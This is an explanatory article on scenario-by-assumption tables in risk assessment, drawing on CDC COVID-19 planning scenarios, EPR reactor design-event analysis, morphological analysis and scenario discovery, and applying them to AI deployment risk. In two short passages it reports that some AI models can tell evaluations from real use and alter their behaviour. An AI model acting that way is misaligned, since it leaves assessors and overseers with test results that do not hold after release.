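# Scenario-by-assumption tables in AI risk assessment

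## What is a scenario-by-assumption table?

A scenario-by-assumption table is a grid that risk assessors use to calculate risk under different assumptions, since they rarely know all the numbers they need. Scenarios run along one side and uncertain factors along the other, and each cell holds the value the assessor assumes for that factor in that scenario. Often a further line gives the resulting risk for each scenario. The name is not a standard term. Epidemiologists, climate scientists and nuclear engineers all make such tables but call them different things. People who assess AI systems have a similar need because the harm a system does depends on who uses it and for what, which nobody fully knows before release.

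### The CDC planning scenarios

CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020) is a clear example. CDC, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, developed it with another federal office for officials and modellers who were preparing for the epidemic. It first posted the document in May 2020, revised it as evidence came in, and issued the final version on 19 March 2021. Five factors differ between the scenarios. These are the final values for four of them:

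| Factor | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 (best estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Infections that never cause symptoms | 15% | 70% | 15% | 70% | 30% |
| Infectiousness of people who never have symptoms, relative to those who do | 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Transmission before symptoms begin | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

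R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects in a population with no immunity and no countermeasures. The last row gives the share of infections passed on before symptoms start, counting only those passed on by people who develop symptoms.

The fifth factor is the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, counting infections that nobody noticed. CDC sets it separately for each age group. In scenario 5 it is 20 deaths per million infections for people under 18, 500 for ages 18 to 49, 6,000 for ages 50 to 64, and 90,000 for ages 65 and over. Scenarios 1 and 2 use lower values (6, 150, 1,800 and 26,000), and scenarios 3 and 4 use higher ones (80, 1,700, 20,000 and 270,000). The high values are ten to thirteen times the low ones, depending on age.

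Scenarios 1 to 4 thus combine lower and upper bounds, but these bounds are not strict limits. The range for R0 comes from the widest confidence interval in one early study of Wuhan. In its notes, CDC also cites a study with a median estimate of 5.7 for the same city, well above the table's 4.0. The figures for relative infectiousness are even less certain. Transmission by people without symptoms is hard to observe, so CDC inferred these figures from studies of how much virus people shed, and calls them assumptions.

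The three percentages matter more in combination than they seem to singly. Write *a* for the share of infections that never cause symptoms, *r* for the relative infectiousness of those people, and *b* for the share of transmission before symptoms among the rest. The share of all transmission that comes from people with no symptoms at the time is then

(*ar* + (1 − *a*)*b*) / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)).

With the table's values, this is 33% in scenario 1, 62% in scenario 5 and 91% in scenario 2. Isolating everyone the moment they feel ill could therefore prevent up to 67% of transmission in scenario 1, but at most 9% in scenario 2. The choice between isolating the sick and asking everybody to wear a mask depends partly on which scenario is closer to the truth.

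But the table leaves out most of the possible columns. If the fatality ratios for all ages count as one factor, five factors at two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and CDC shows four. R0 and the fatality ratio are always both low or both high, which cuts the number to 16, and the three percentages for silent spread also rise and fall together, which cuts it to four. So there is no column for a virus that spreads fast but kills few of the people it infects, or for one that spreads slowly but kills many. A modeller who runs scenarios 1 and 3 will get more deaths in scenario 3, but cannot tell from those two runs how much of the increase comes from faster spread and how much from greater severity.

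Other uncertain factors are the same in all five scenarios. A second table lists these shared values, including an estimate of 11 true infections for every reported case, although the estimates behind that figure ranged from 6 to 24 depending on the place.

CDC also says it left out changes in behaviour, social distancing and other interventions, and the emergence of new variants. The fatality ratios don't account for hospitals filling up. Leaving out interventions makes sense, because modellers were meant to add them and compare their effects. But the table gave modellers nothing to start from if they wanted to include a new variant.

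### Scenarios, assumptions and deployment conditions

A scenario is a described course of events, or state of the world, on which a risk estimate is conditional. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adds in its glossary that a scenario's assumptions should be coherent and consistent with one another. Some combinations of assumptions could not occur together, which is one good reason to leave them out.

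An assumption is an uncertain value or statement that an analyst takes as given in a calculation. An analyst makes an assumption by fixing a parameter (a number that a model needs as input, such as R0) without knowing its true value. Many other assumptions, such as "no new variant will appear", are not parameters, and they are easier to overlook because they have no number attached.

Some rows of a table may hold choices instead of unknowns. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) separate interventions, which a decision maker controls at least in part, from uncertainties, which no decision maker controls. They concede that the distinction depends on the reader. A vaccination recommendation is a decision for the agency that issues it but an uncertainty for a hospital that has to plan around it.

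For AI systems, much of the uncertainty is about deployment conditions: who uses a system, how much, with which tools and safeguards, and in what surroundings. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, cover only some of these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they may omit tools, users, permissions, incentives and combinations of components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that understanding the risk requires looking at actual deployments. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. A safety score is therefore conditional, like a death toll computed from one of CDC's columns. It holds for the conditions of the test, and applying it to other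 conditions requires further assumptions, which should be written down.

### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk in a way that suits tables well. They first separate risk from uncertainty. An heir who does not know whether a relative has left them one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk, because risk also involves some possible loss. Analysing a risk then means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

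Each answer takes the form of a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), in which *s* describes a scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* measures the damage. The risk is the whole set,

*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*,

or in other words a table with one line per scenario. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a sample line: a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01%, that costs $100,000, injures two people, harms the environment and embarrasses the company.

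Kaplan and Garrick object to the familiar formula that risk is probability times consequence. In an invented example that shows why, plant A can have one of three accidents in a year, which kill 1, 10 or 100 people with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Plant B can have only one kind of accident, which kills one person and has a probability of 0.3. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths and adding the results gives 0.3 expected deaths a year for both plants. But plant A has a chance of about 1 in 90 of killing ten people or more, and plant B has none. The single number omits this difference, which most people living nearby would ask about. Kaplan and Garrick instead recommend a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

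They also address the objection that any list of scenarios is finite while the ways for things to go wrong are not. They add a line labelled "other" for everything that nobody has thought of. They argue that evidence can inform its probability like any other, and that we always know at least that no such event has happened yet, because it would then have its own line. This evidence is stronger for old technologies than for new ones. For example, if an event strikes a plant at random once a century on average, the chance of ten years without it is about 90%, so ten such years are hardly a reason to rule it out. A thousand plant-years without the event would be a good reason to do so.

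By this definition, CDC's grid is only part of a risk assessment. It describes in some detail what can happen, but the consequences have to come from an epidemic model that takes a column as its input. The grid gives no probability for any scenario, which determines how readers can interpret the results.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is an unconditional prediction of what will happen, ideally with probabilities. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held. Runge and colleagues point out that both rest on assumptions. Forecasters include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the prediction, while people making projections represent some of it as separate scenarios, usually without estimating how likely each scenario is.

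Projections can become a forecast if someone supplies the missing probabilities. For any outcome *E*,

P(*E*) = P(*E* | *s*₁) P(*s*₁) + P(*E* | *s*₂) P(*s*₂) + … + P(*E* | *s*ₙ) P(*s*ₙ).

If hospitals overflow with probability 0.6 in a severe scenario and 0.1 in a mild one, and the severe scenario has a probability of 0.25, the forecast is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225 (these numbers are also invented). Runge and colleagues say that the scenarios in such an average must together represent the full uncertainty about the factors that matter. Four corners and a centre point, chosen as bounds, do not obviously meet this condition, and averaging CDC's five columns would give a number with no clear meaning.

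Scenario 5 is a best estimate of the properties of the virus, which makes it easy to mistake for a forecast of the epidemic. A model that used those values alone would describe an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour. CDC states that the parameters are not predictions of the expected effects of COVID-19. Similarly, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and stress-testing policy, not as predictions.

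The distinction also affects what one can learn afterwards. A forecast can be checked against events. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that language model developers state, before a release, the rates of misbehaviour they expect, and then compare them with what users encounter. A projection can be fairly compared with events only if its conditions came about, at least roughly. Otherwise, an error may come from the projection's model or from its scenario, and a correct result may be luck.

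### Chance and ignorance

The numbers in a table can be uncertain for two reasons, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates in NUREG-1855, its guidance on reactor risk. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and cannot be reduced by learning more about the system, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be. Even if everyone knew that an epidemic's R0 was exactly 2.5, one infected person might infect nobody and the next might infect ten, because R0 is an average. That variation is aleatory. Not knowing whether R0 is nearer to 2 or to 4 is epistemic, and better data can reduce that uncertainty. The differences between CDC's columns reflect epistemic uncertainty. Chance enters later, when a modeller simulates an epidemic many times with the same column and gets a different result each time.

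The NRC divides ignorance further, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of an input, which analysts can express as a range or a probability distribution. Model uncertainty arises when experts have several ways to represent something and don't agree on which is right, such as how the seals of a reactor's coolant pump behave when they lose cooling. Analysts usually make one assumption and test how much the result changes under another. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the analysis leaves out. Sometimes analysts know about the gap, as CDC knew about variants, and the NRC then accepts a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item matters little. For gaps nobody knows about, it relies on other methods, such as safety margins. A table can easily include uncertain parameters, and it can include rival models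 if someone gives them a row, but it can't include an omission nobody knows about.

### What a table is for

The table's most obvious benefit is that it makes assumptions visible. A reader of CDC's table can find the R0 of 4.0, follow the note to the study behind it, and dispute the value, whereas a reader given only a projected death toll has to guess what went into it. A shared table also makes results comparable. If two teams test two policies on the same column, a difference between their results does not come from different assumptions about the virus. Runge and colleagues distinguish six purposes for sets of scenarios, nearly all of which depend on this kind of controlled comparison.

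Tables also help to locate disagreement. Where evidence is thin and people start from different hunches, it seems they can disagree about a risk even with identical information, although Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people in that position must arrive at the same risk. Two teams with different answers can compare their tables row by row. Any row that differs shows them what to argue about or measure. If every row matches, the dispute is about the models.

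All this is hardest to achieve with a responsive factor, which is an uncertain factor whose value depends on what the assessor or defender does, tests or publishes. For example, CDC notes that the share of transmission before symptoms depends on how quickly and effectively people quarantine, so a policy chosen with the table's help can change a number in the table. This difficulty is greater with AI systems. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, so the value an assessor measures in a test may not apply after release.

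## How do engineers use tables of design events?

Nuclear engineers use scenario-by-assumption tables to decide whether a reactor design is safe enough to build. The tables list design events, which are accidents that the designers must show the plant can withstand. For each event, the designers fix pessimistic assumptions in advance, calculate what would happen and compare the result with a limit. This is stricter than CDC's approach of giving modellers low and high values to choose from. Most of the designers' assumptions are bounding values, which lie at the unfavourable end of a range, so that the real outcome should be no worse.

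The UK EPR is a good example because its safety report is public. The French utility EDF and the reactor builder AREVA wrote the report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which accepted the design in December 2012. The EPR is a pressurised water reactor, in which water at about 155 bar carries heat from the core to four steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine.

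### Which events go on the list?

EDF and AREVA's *Assumptions and Requirements for the PCC Accident Analyses* (2012) sets out the procedure ("PCC" stands for plant condition category, a class of events with similar frequencies). The designers look for events that could threaten control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the fuel, or confinement of radioactive material. Each event has a single cause, such as a failed component, an operator's mistake or the loss of grid power. The designers then sort the events by how often they expect them:

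| Class | Expected frequency per year | Events | Examples | Fuel rods that may develop a steam film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transients | More than 1 in 100 | 19 | Turbine trip, loss of one coolant pump | None |
| Incidents | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 16 | Small coolant leak, one broken steam generator tube | Under 10% |
| Accidents | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | Break in a steam line, ejection of a control rod | Under 10% |

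The last column includes a limit on boiling because, if the water around a fuel rod boils too hard, a film of steam covers the rod and traps the heat, which can damage the metal cladding. Some events have other limits, such as keeping the cladding below 1,200°C after a coolant leak. The radiation limits are also strictest for the most frequent events. A transient, for example, must stay within the limits for normal operation. The classes are thus a coarse version of the curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommend, since they allow less damage from more frequent events.

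The designers don't simulate all 50 events, because simulating one event can also cover a milder one. It isn't always obvious which event is worse. EDF's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* compares a safety valve that sticks open, which is equivalent to a 30 cm² hole, with a 20 cm² break in a pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor. The pipe break is worse even though the hole is smaller, because it leaves only one high-pressure injection pump to refill the reactor, while the stuck valve leaves two. The valve also lets out steam, so less mass escapes than if it let out water. EDF therefore analyses the pipe break and not the valve.

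Frequency cut-offs also leave some room for judgement. EDF and AREVA's *Adequacy of the UK EPR design regarding functional diversity* (2012) examines what happens if a frequent event coincides with the loss of a whole safety function. It counts an event as frequent if its frequency is above 1 in 1,000 per year. The small coolant leak is rarer, at about 6 in 10,000 per year, but the report includes it to check for a cliff edge, a point where slightly worse conditions lead to a much worse outcome.

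The list can have gaps, and some are found only in review. ONR found that EDF and AREVA had provided no design-basis safety case for losing essential support systems. In another case, EDF and AREVA themselves found that the normal water supply could keep up with the leak from a completely broken steam generator tube. ONR explains that the water level would therefore not fall far enough to shut the reactor down automatically. The companies proposed a design change. The tube break was already on the list, so a complete list would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

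### One event worked through

To fill in a row, the designers need starting conditions. EDF and AREVA's *Plant Characteristics taken into account in the Accident Analyses* (2012) gives a nominal value for each quantity and the maximum error in steady operation, which allows for measurement error and normal fluctuations. Analysts add or subtract the error, whichever makes the event worse. These are the values at full power, with those that EDF assumes for a break in a main steam line:

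| Quantity | Nominal value | Maximum error | Steam line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core power | 100% | ±2% | 102% |
| Coolant pressure | 155 bar | ±2.5 bar | 152.5 bar |
| Average coolant temperature | 312.7°C | ±2.5°C | 315.2°C |
| Water level in the pressuriser | 56% | ±8.5% | 56% |
| Water level in the steam generators | 49% | ±5% | 54% |

The pressuriser is the tank that regulates coolant pressure. The levels are percentages of the measuring range.

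A broken steam line is dangerous because it cools the reactor too much. Steam rushes out, the water in the steam generator boils faster and draws more heat from the coolant, and colder coolant returns to the core. Colder water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which speeds up the nuclear reaction and raises power when the plant should be shutting down.

The designers then assume one further equipment failure, wherever it would do the most harm. For this event, they assume that the most effective control rod stays stuck outside the core when the others drop in. Other rules are pessimistic too. Designers generally count equipment without a safety classification only if it makes things worse, and they assume that control room operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes after a clear warning. Some rules are more generous. Apart from the chosen failure, designers assume that the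 remaining safety systems work and that the operators follow their procedures without mistakes.

EDF ran the calculation at full power for breaks from 20 cm² up to a complete break of the pipe. The worst was 1,400 cm², smaller than a complete break. Two signals can shut the reactor down, one for a rapid fall in steam pressure and one for fuel rods that are close to developing a steam film, and the worst break is at the size where one signal takes over from the other. For that size, the reactor shuts down after 9.5 seconds and power peaks at 118.9% of its normal maximum. The design passes because 2% of the rods develop a steam film and the limit is 10%.

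EDF also started the event from hot shutdown, with the reactor off but the coolant still hot. This time it measured the margin as the heat flow that would create a steam film divided by the actual heat flow. This ratio had to stay above 1.12. Its lowest value was 2.98 with the stuck rod alone and 2.94 when an injection pump also failed. Shutting down the main coolant pumps early in the event raised the lowest value to 6.35, because less cold water then reached the core. A failure can therefore increase the margin, so assuming as many failures as possible would not have produced the worst case.

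### Why is there no single worst case?

It would be simpler to have one column of worst values and use it for every event. But the unfavourable direction differs between events. A steam line break is dangerous because it removes too much heat, while a coolant leak is dangerous because too little water is left to remove it. EDF therefore makes opposite assumptions about the same equipment:

| Factor | Steam line break | Small coolant leak at power |
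|---|---|---|
| Flow of emergency water to the steam generators | Maximum, 120 tonnes an hour | Minimum, 90 tonnes an hour |
| Temperature of that water | 10°C | 50°C |
| Temperature of water injected into the reactor | 15°C | 50°C |
| Loss of grid power | Not assumed, because it would help | Assumed, because it does harm |

EDF also raises or lowers the pressure depending on the event. It subtracts 2.5 bar for the steam line break at full power and adds 2.5 bar for a leak during one of the shutdown states. In the leak, higher pressure pushes more water out through the hole and makes it harder for the injection pumps to add more.

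For each event, the analyst needs the values of the uncertain factors that cause the most damage, and these values differ from one event to another. A single column that combined the worst values for all events wouldn't be the worst case for any particular event, and it would describe an impossible reactor, because emergency water can't be at 10°C and 50°C at once.

The end of a range gives a bound only if damage keeps rising, or keeps falling, across the whole range. When the worst value is somewhere in the middle, as with the 1,400 cm² break, analysts have to search for it. EDF did so with eight break sizes at full power.

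A safety improvement can make some accidents worse. During the design work, EDF and AREVA changed the control rods so that they absorbed more neutrons. This gave more margin for shutting the reactor down, and most of the old calculations remained valid because they assumed weaker rods. But if pressure ejects a rod from the core, the reaction speeds up more when that rod is a stronger absorber, so the companies had to analyse that accident with the new design.

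### Bounding values or best estimates?

Instead of using bounding values, analysts can use the most realistic value of each input, calculate a best estimate, and state how uncertain the result is. The EPR rules allow analysts either to set every important parameter to an unfavourable value or to combine the uncertainties statistically. If they quantify the uncertainty of the result, they must show with at least 95% confidence that the design meets the criteria.

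EDF and AREVA add different margins for different design events when they estimate the heat from radioactive decay, which continues after a reactor shuts down. For most events, they add 12.34% to their best estimate over the first 30 minutes. This is 1.645 standard deviations, so the true value should exceed the total only 5% of the time. For the early stage of a coolant leak, they add two standard deviations, or 15%.

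Setting several inputs to such values at once is more pessimistic than it looks. Suppose three independent errors add up, and each has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Taking the 95% value of each gives a total margin of 3 × 1.645σ, or about 4.9σ. But the standard deviation of the sum is √3σ, so a margin of about 2.8σ would cover 95% of cases, while the 4.9σ margin covers about 99.8%.

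That extra caution is useful when nobody trusts the distributions, but it means a reader can no longer tell how much margin there is or how likely the calculated outcome is. Designers who spend money on a very unlikely combination may also neglect a more likely one.

### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

All of this is deterministic safety analysis, in which engineers check whether a plant can withstand a limited set of design events. In probabilistic safety analysis, they follow many more sequences of failures and estimate how often each would occur. They then add up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the core to get a total per reactor-year. They normally use best estimates, because adding numbers that are pessimistic to different degrees would distort comparisons. EDF and AREVA's *Level 1 PSA* includes human error and common-cause failures, in which one cause disables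 several pieces of equipment.

In an example with invented numbers, a leak occurs once in 1,000 years, and either of two pumps can cope with it. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail during a leak with a frequency of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year. If 5% of each pump's failures instead have a shared cause that disables both, the frequency is 0.001 × (0.0005 + 0.0095²), which is almost six times as high. A deterministic analysis that assumes one failed pump passes the design in both cases, because the other pump copes.

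The probabilistic calculation shows the difference, but only if somebody can estimate the 5%. Such figures are hard to get for rare failures, and the total omits any sequence that nobody has thought of. The deterministic test needs fewer numbers and gives a clear yes or no, which is easier to enforce. It still relies on probabilities, because the designers need frequencies to put events into classes.

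Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks. They recommend the same combination for advanced AI, but say that its opacity hinders strong deterministic guarantees. They call for research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove.

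The comparison shows that combining the two methods is common in quite different fields. It is weaker evidence that the combination makes those fields safe, since they also have inspections, incident reporting and, in some cases, decades of experience. Still, the methods' different weaknesses are a good reason to use both.

### What happened at Fukushima?

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The operating reactors shut down and emergency diesel generators started, as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami arrived that was much higher than the plant was designed to withstand. It flooded nearly all the generators, and three reactors melted down.

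The most obvious error was that the bounding value was too low. Pessimism about other factors could not make up for this, since assuming 102% power instead of 100% does not help when a wave comes over the wall. The flood also disabled together equipment that would otherwise have failed independently. The EPR rules, for instance, let analysts assume that one of four generators fails while another is out for maintenance, which leaves two, but a flood can disable all four.

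Defenders of the method reply that designers should also analyse events outside the set of design events, which is called the design basis. EDF's *Risk Reduction Analysis (RRC-A)* covers "design extension conditions", in which several things fail together, such as station blackout, when a plant loses both the grid and its main emergency generators. The category existed before the Fukushima accident, but the accident made it much harder to treat such analyses as optional. For Hinkley Point C, the English plant that uses the EPR design, ONR reviewed the company's response to Fukushima together with its analysis of severe accidents.

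This reply is only partly convincing, because the list of extension conditions may also leave out something worse. But EDF and AREVA also have a category that starts from the damage instead of a cause. The analysts assume that the core has already melted and ask how to prevent a large release of radioactive material. These protections can work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the meltdown, unless the same cause also disabled them.

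### What does the method take for granted?

The calculations depend on well-understood physics. EDF's computer code for coolant leaks, CATHARE, has been checked against about 300 tests of components and separate physical effects, and 27 tests in facilities that simulate a whole cooling system. This gives engineers some grounds for calculating an accident that has never happened. Today's advanced AI systems lack an equivalent. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit these systems to data and have no complete blueprint of their internal logic. A developer can measure what a model does in a test, but cannot calculate with similar confidence what it will do under untested conditions.

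The method also needs a bounded list of events. Reactor designers missed some cases even though a reactor has one purpose and a known set of pipes, pumps and valves. The list may be almost as bounded for an AI system that only reads X-rays in one hospital, but not for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new tasks for it and connecting it to new tools.

Finally, the uncertain factors must not change in response to the analysis. EDF could publish the finding that 1,400 cm² is the worst break size without making a break of that size more likely. But attackers can read about an AI system's weakest point and target it, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

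## How are the scenarios chosen, and do they hold up?

EDF could work out which scenarios to calculate because engineers know what makes a coolant leak worse. People planning for an epidemic or the spread of AI know much less about their subject. They can imagine far more scenarios than anyone could run or read, so they have to pick a few, and which ones are useful depends on what the table is for.

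### Six purposes

Runge and colleagues list six purposes for a set of scenarios. They applied the list to the first 17 rounds of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, where several research teams ran the same scenarios through their own epidemic models. The factors that differ between the scenarios are the axes of the design.

| Purpose | What goes on the axes | What the users want to know | Hub rounds |
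|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Interventions only | Which intervention works best? | 3 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Uncertainties only | Which unknown matters most? | 1 |
| Situational awareness | Uncertainties only | What may be coming, and how can we prepare? | 6 |
| Horizon scanning | Uncertainties only, with extreme values | What might surprise us? | 1 |
| Forecasting | Uncertainties only, with a probability for each scenario | What will happen? | 0 |
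| Value of information | An intervention and an uncertainty | Would knowing more change our choice? | 6 |

For four of these purposes, the axes show only uncertainties, but the appropriate values differ. For sensitivity analysis or situational awareness, Runge and colleagues suggest the ends of an 80% to 95% confidence interval. Horizon scanners deliberately choose more extreme values to find futures in which the existing measures would fail. Widely spaced values make an effect easier to detect, but they make it riskier to assume that the effect changes linearly between them.

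Runge and colleagues consider the value-of-information design the most important one for decision makers. Suppose an AI developer can either publish a model or offer it as a monitored service, and does not know how many skilled attackers would use it. If the monitored service does less harm whether attackers are few or many, the developer can choose without finding out the number. But if the ranking of the two options depends on the number, it is worth investigating. In the Hub's six rounds of this kind, the ranking of the options never changed. That is good news for the officials who had to choose, but Runge and colleagues also wonder whether the designers had picked the wrong uncertainties.

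Some factors are both interventions and uncertainties. Vaccination coverage depends on what agencies recommend and also on what people then decide to do. Its category can even change over time for the same audience. Runge and colleagues count vaccination as an intervention in the Hub's first four rounds, when agencies were deciding how strongly to promote it and how to share out scarce doses. They count it as an uncertainty in round 5 because, by May 2021, the agencies seemed resigned to whatever the public would do. Similarly, the safeguards on an AI model are an intervention for the developer, who chooses them, but an uncertainty for a government planning for misuse, which has to guess what they will be and how well they will work.

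### Two axes and four scenarios

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to take two factors, give each a low and a high value, and use all four combinations. Nearly every Hub round had this 2×2 design. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its four futures for 2030 the same way, from the pace of AI progress and how well workers' skills keep up. In "Supercharged Progress", for example, AI advances exponentially and most workers are ready for it.

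Four scenarios are easy to explain and compare, but two axes are rarely enough, so designers combine several factors into one. In round 2, the Hub's designers had three decisions to cover, on distancing, masks and vaccine supply. Of the eight possible combinations, they kept the most optimistic and the most pessimistic. In round 11, about the new Omicron variant, they instead paired high transmissibility with low immune escape (the ability to infect people who already have some immunity), and low transmissibility with high immune escape. Either pairing could explain why Omicron was spreading so fast. Grouping the optimistic values together and the pessimistic values together gives a wide range of outcomes, but scenarios that each fit the data are more likely to be true.

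### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it for problems that have many parts and are hard to solve by calculation. Analysts list several possible values for each factor, identify pairs of values that can't occur together, and remove every combination that contains such a pair.

This is an invented example with five deployment conditions for an AI model:

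| Condition | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Access | Open weights, public online service, approved customers only |
| Monitoring by the provider | Full, partial, none |
| Tools | None, reading files and web pages, acting in other software |
| Human oversight | Approval of every action, spot checks, none |
| Main users | Trained staff, general public, other computer programs |

Open weights means that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. With three values for each of the five conditions, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Reading a description of each would be tedious, so the analysts check pairs of values instead. There are 10 pairs of conditions, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 90 pairs to check. The difference grows with the size of the table. Ten conditions with three values each would have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values.

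Suppose the analysts decide that a provider cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers. They then rule out open weights with full monitoring and open weights with partial monitoring. Each of these pairs occurs in 3³ = 27 combinations, because each of the other three conditions can take any of three values. No combination contains both pairs, so the analysts remove 54 combinations and keep 189.

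Even this simple judgement is open to dispute, because a developer that publishes its weights may also run the model for paying customers, whom it can monitor. If that counts as partial monitoring, publishing the weights rules out only full monitoring, and 216 combinations remain. Analysts should therefore record why they ruled out each pair.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human civilisation might develop and which signs of it would be visible from far away, shows one way to choose scenarios. A language model wrote short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair of values. The researchers reviewed these arguments, scored each pair from 0 to 3, and eliminated 8 of the 20 pairs.

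Checking pairs can also miss conflicts between three values. For example, any two of scarce computing power, very capable AI and wide use of AI are compatible. Scarce computing power is compatible with very capable AI if few people use that AI, and with wide use if most people use small models. But it's hard to see how everybody could use very capable AI all day when computing power is scarce.

*Polyscene* (2026) describes a related method, cross-impact balances, in which analysts estimate how each value influences the others and keep only combinations whose scores are consistent. This is a stricter test than checking whether two values can coexist, but analysts have to make many more judgements.

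Both methods usually leave too many scenarios, so someone has to choose among them. GO-Science, the UK's Government Office for Science, used morphological analysis in 2023 to build its first set of AI scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Those criteria are sensible for testing policies, but they don't measure how likely the five scenarios are, and a different group of experts might have voted for others.

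GO-Science published a new set in June 2026, with six uncertainties and again five scenarios. It acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use, although laws, costs or public distrust could keep use low. A department that wanted to plan for very capable AI that few people are allowed to use would have to write that scenario itself. The health department adapted the set by treating high capability, which GO-Science had treated as uncertain, as given. It kept only the three scenarios that include high capability, because its main question was how the health system would use advanced AI.

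### Scenario discovery

In both methods so far, people choose the scenarios before they know the results. In scenario discovery, analysts model a plan under hundreds or thousands of assumptions, then search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails. Those conditions become the scenario.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND, an American policy research organisation, did this for a water agency in Southern California. The agency had not considered climate change in its 2005 long-term plan. RAND varied six uncertain factors and simulated the plan in 200 cases. It counted a case as a failure if costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in 120 cases.

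The researchers then found that a combination of three factors accounted for the failures. The plan did reasonably well unless rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain that seeps into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all at once. The agency could now prepare for that specific situation. If it kept the same early investments but reviewed the plan every five years and corrected it when supply fell behind, the number of failures dropped to about 30. With more recycling and more storage for dry years as well, the number fell to 25.

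RAND chose the 200 cases to cover a wide range of assumptions, and nobody had agreed on how likely those assumptions were. The 120 failures therefore do not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

To find such conditions, a computer looks for a "box", which is a set of ranges for a few factors that contains many failures and few other cases. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, names three qualities of a good box. Coverage is the share of all failures inside it. Density is the share of cases inside it that are failures. Interpretability is higher when the box restricts fewer factors. For example, if a plan fails in 120 of 200 cases and a box contains 100 cases, including 90 failures, the box's coverage is 90/120 = 75% and its density is 90%. Shrinking the box would usually raise the density and lower the coverage, so the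 analyst has to decide which matters more.

A box also limits each factor separately. If a plan instead fails whenever the sum of two factors is too high, the true boundary is a diagonal line, and any box will miss some failures or include some successes.

Scenario discovery can reveal an unquestioned assumption. When the US Congress debated in 2007 whether to renew federal insurance against terrorism, two government agencies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors, including this compensation, over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the insurance saved taxpayers money.

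To use this method, analysts need a model they can run many times and trust at least roughly. A water agency has one, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will use an AI system. Developers can still run automated tests under many combinations of tools and instructions and search the results in the same way.

### How well did the COVID-19 scenarios hold up?

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of scenario tables against real events. It covers the 14 rounds that the Hub released to the public between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, arranged in a 2×2 design in all but the first. Four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

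Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the real value on each axis fell between the axis's two scenario values. They could assess 19 of the 28 axes, and it did on 14 of them. They lacked suitable data for the other nine, for example on how strictly people followed distancing rules.

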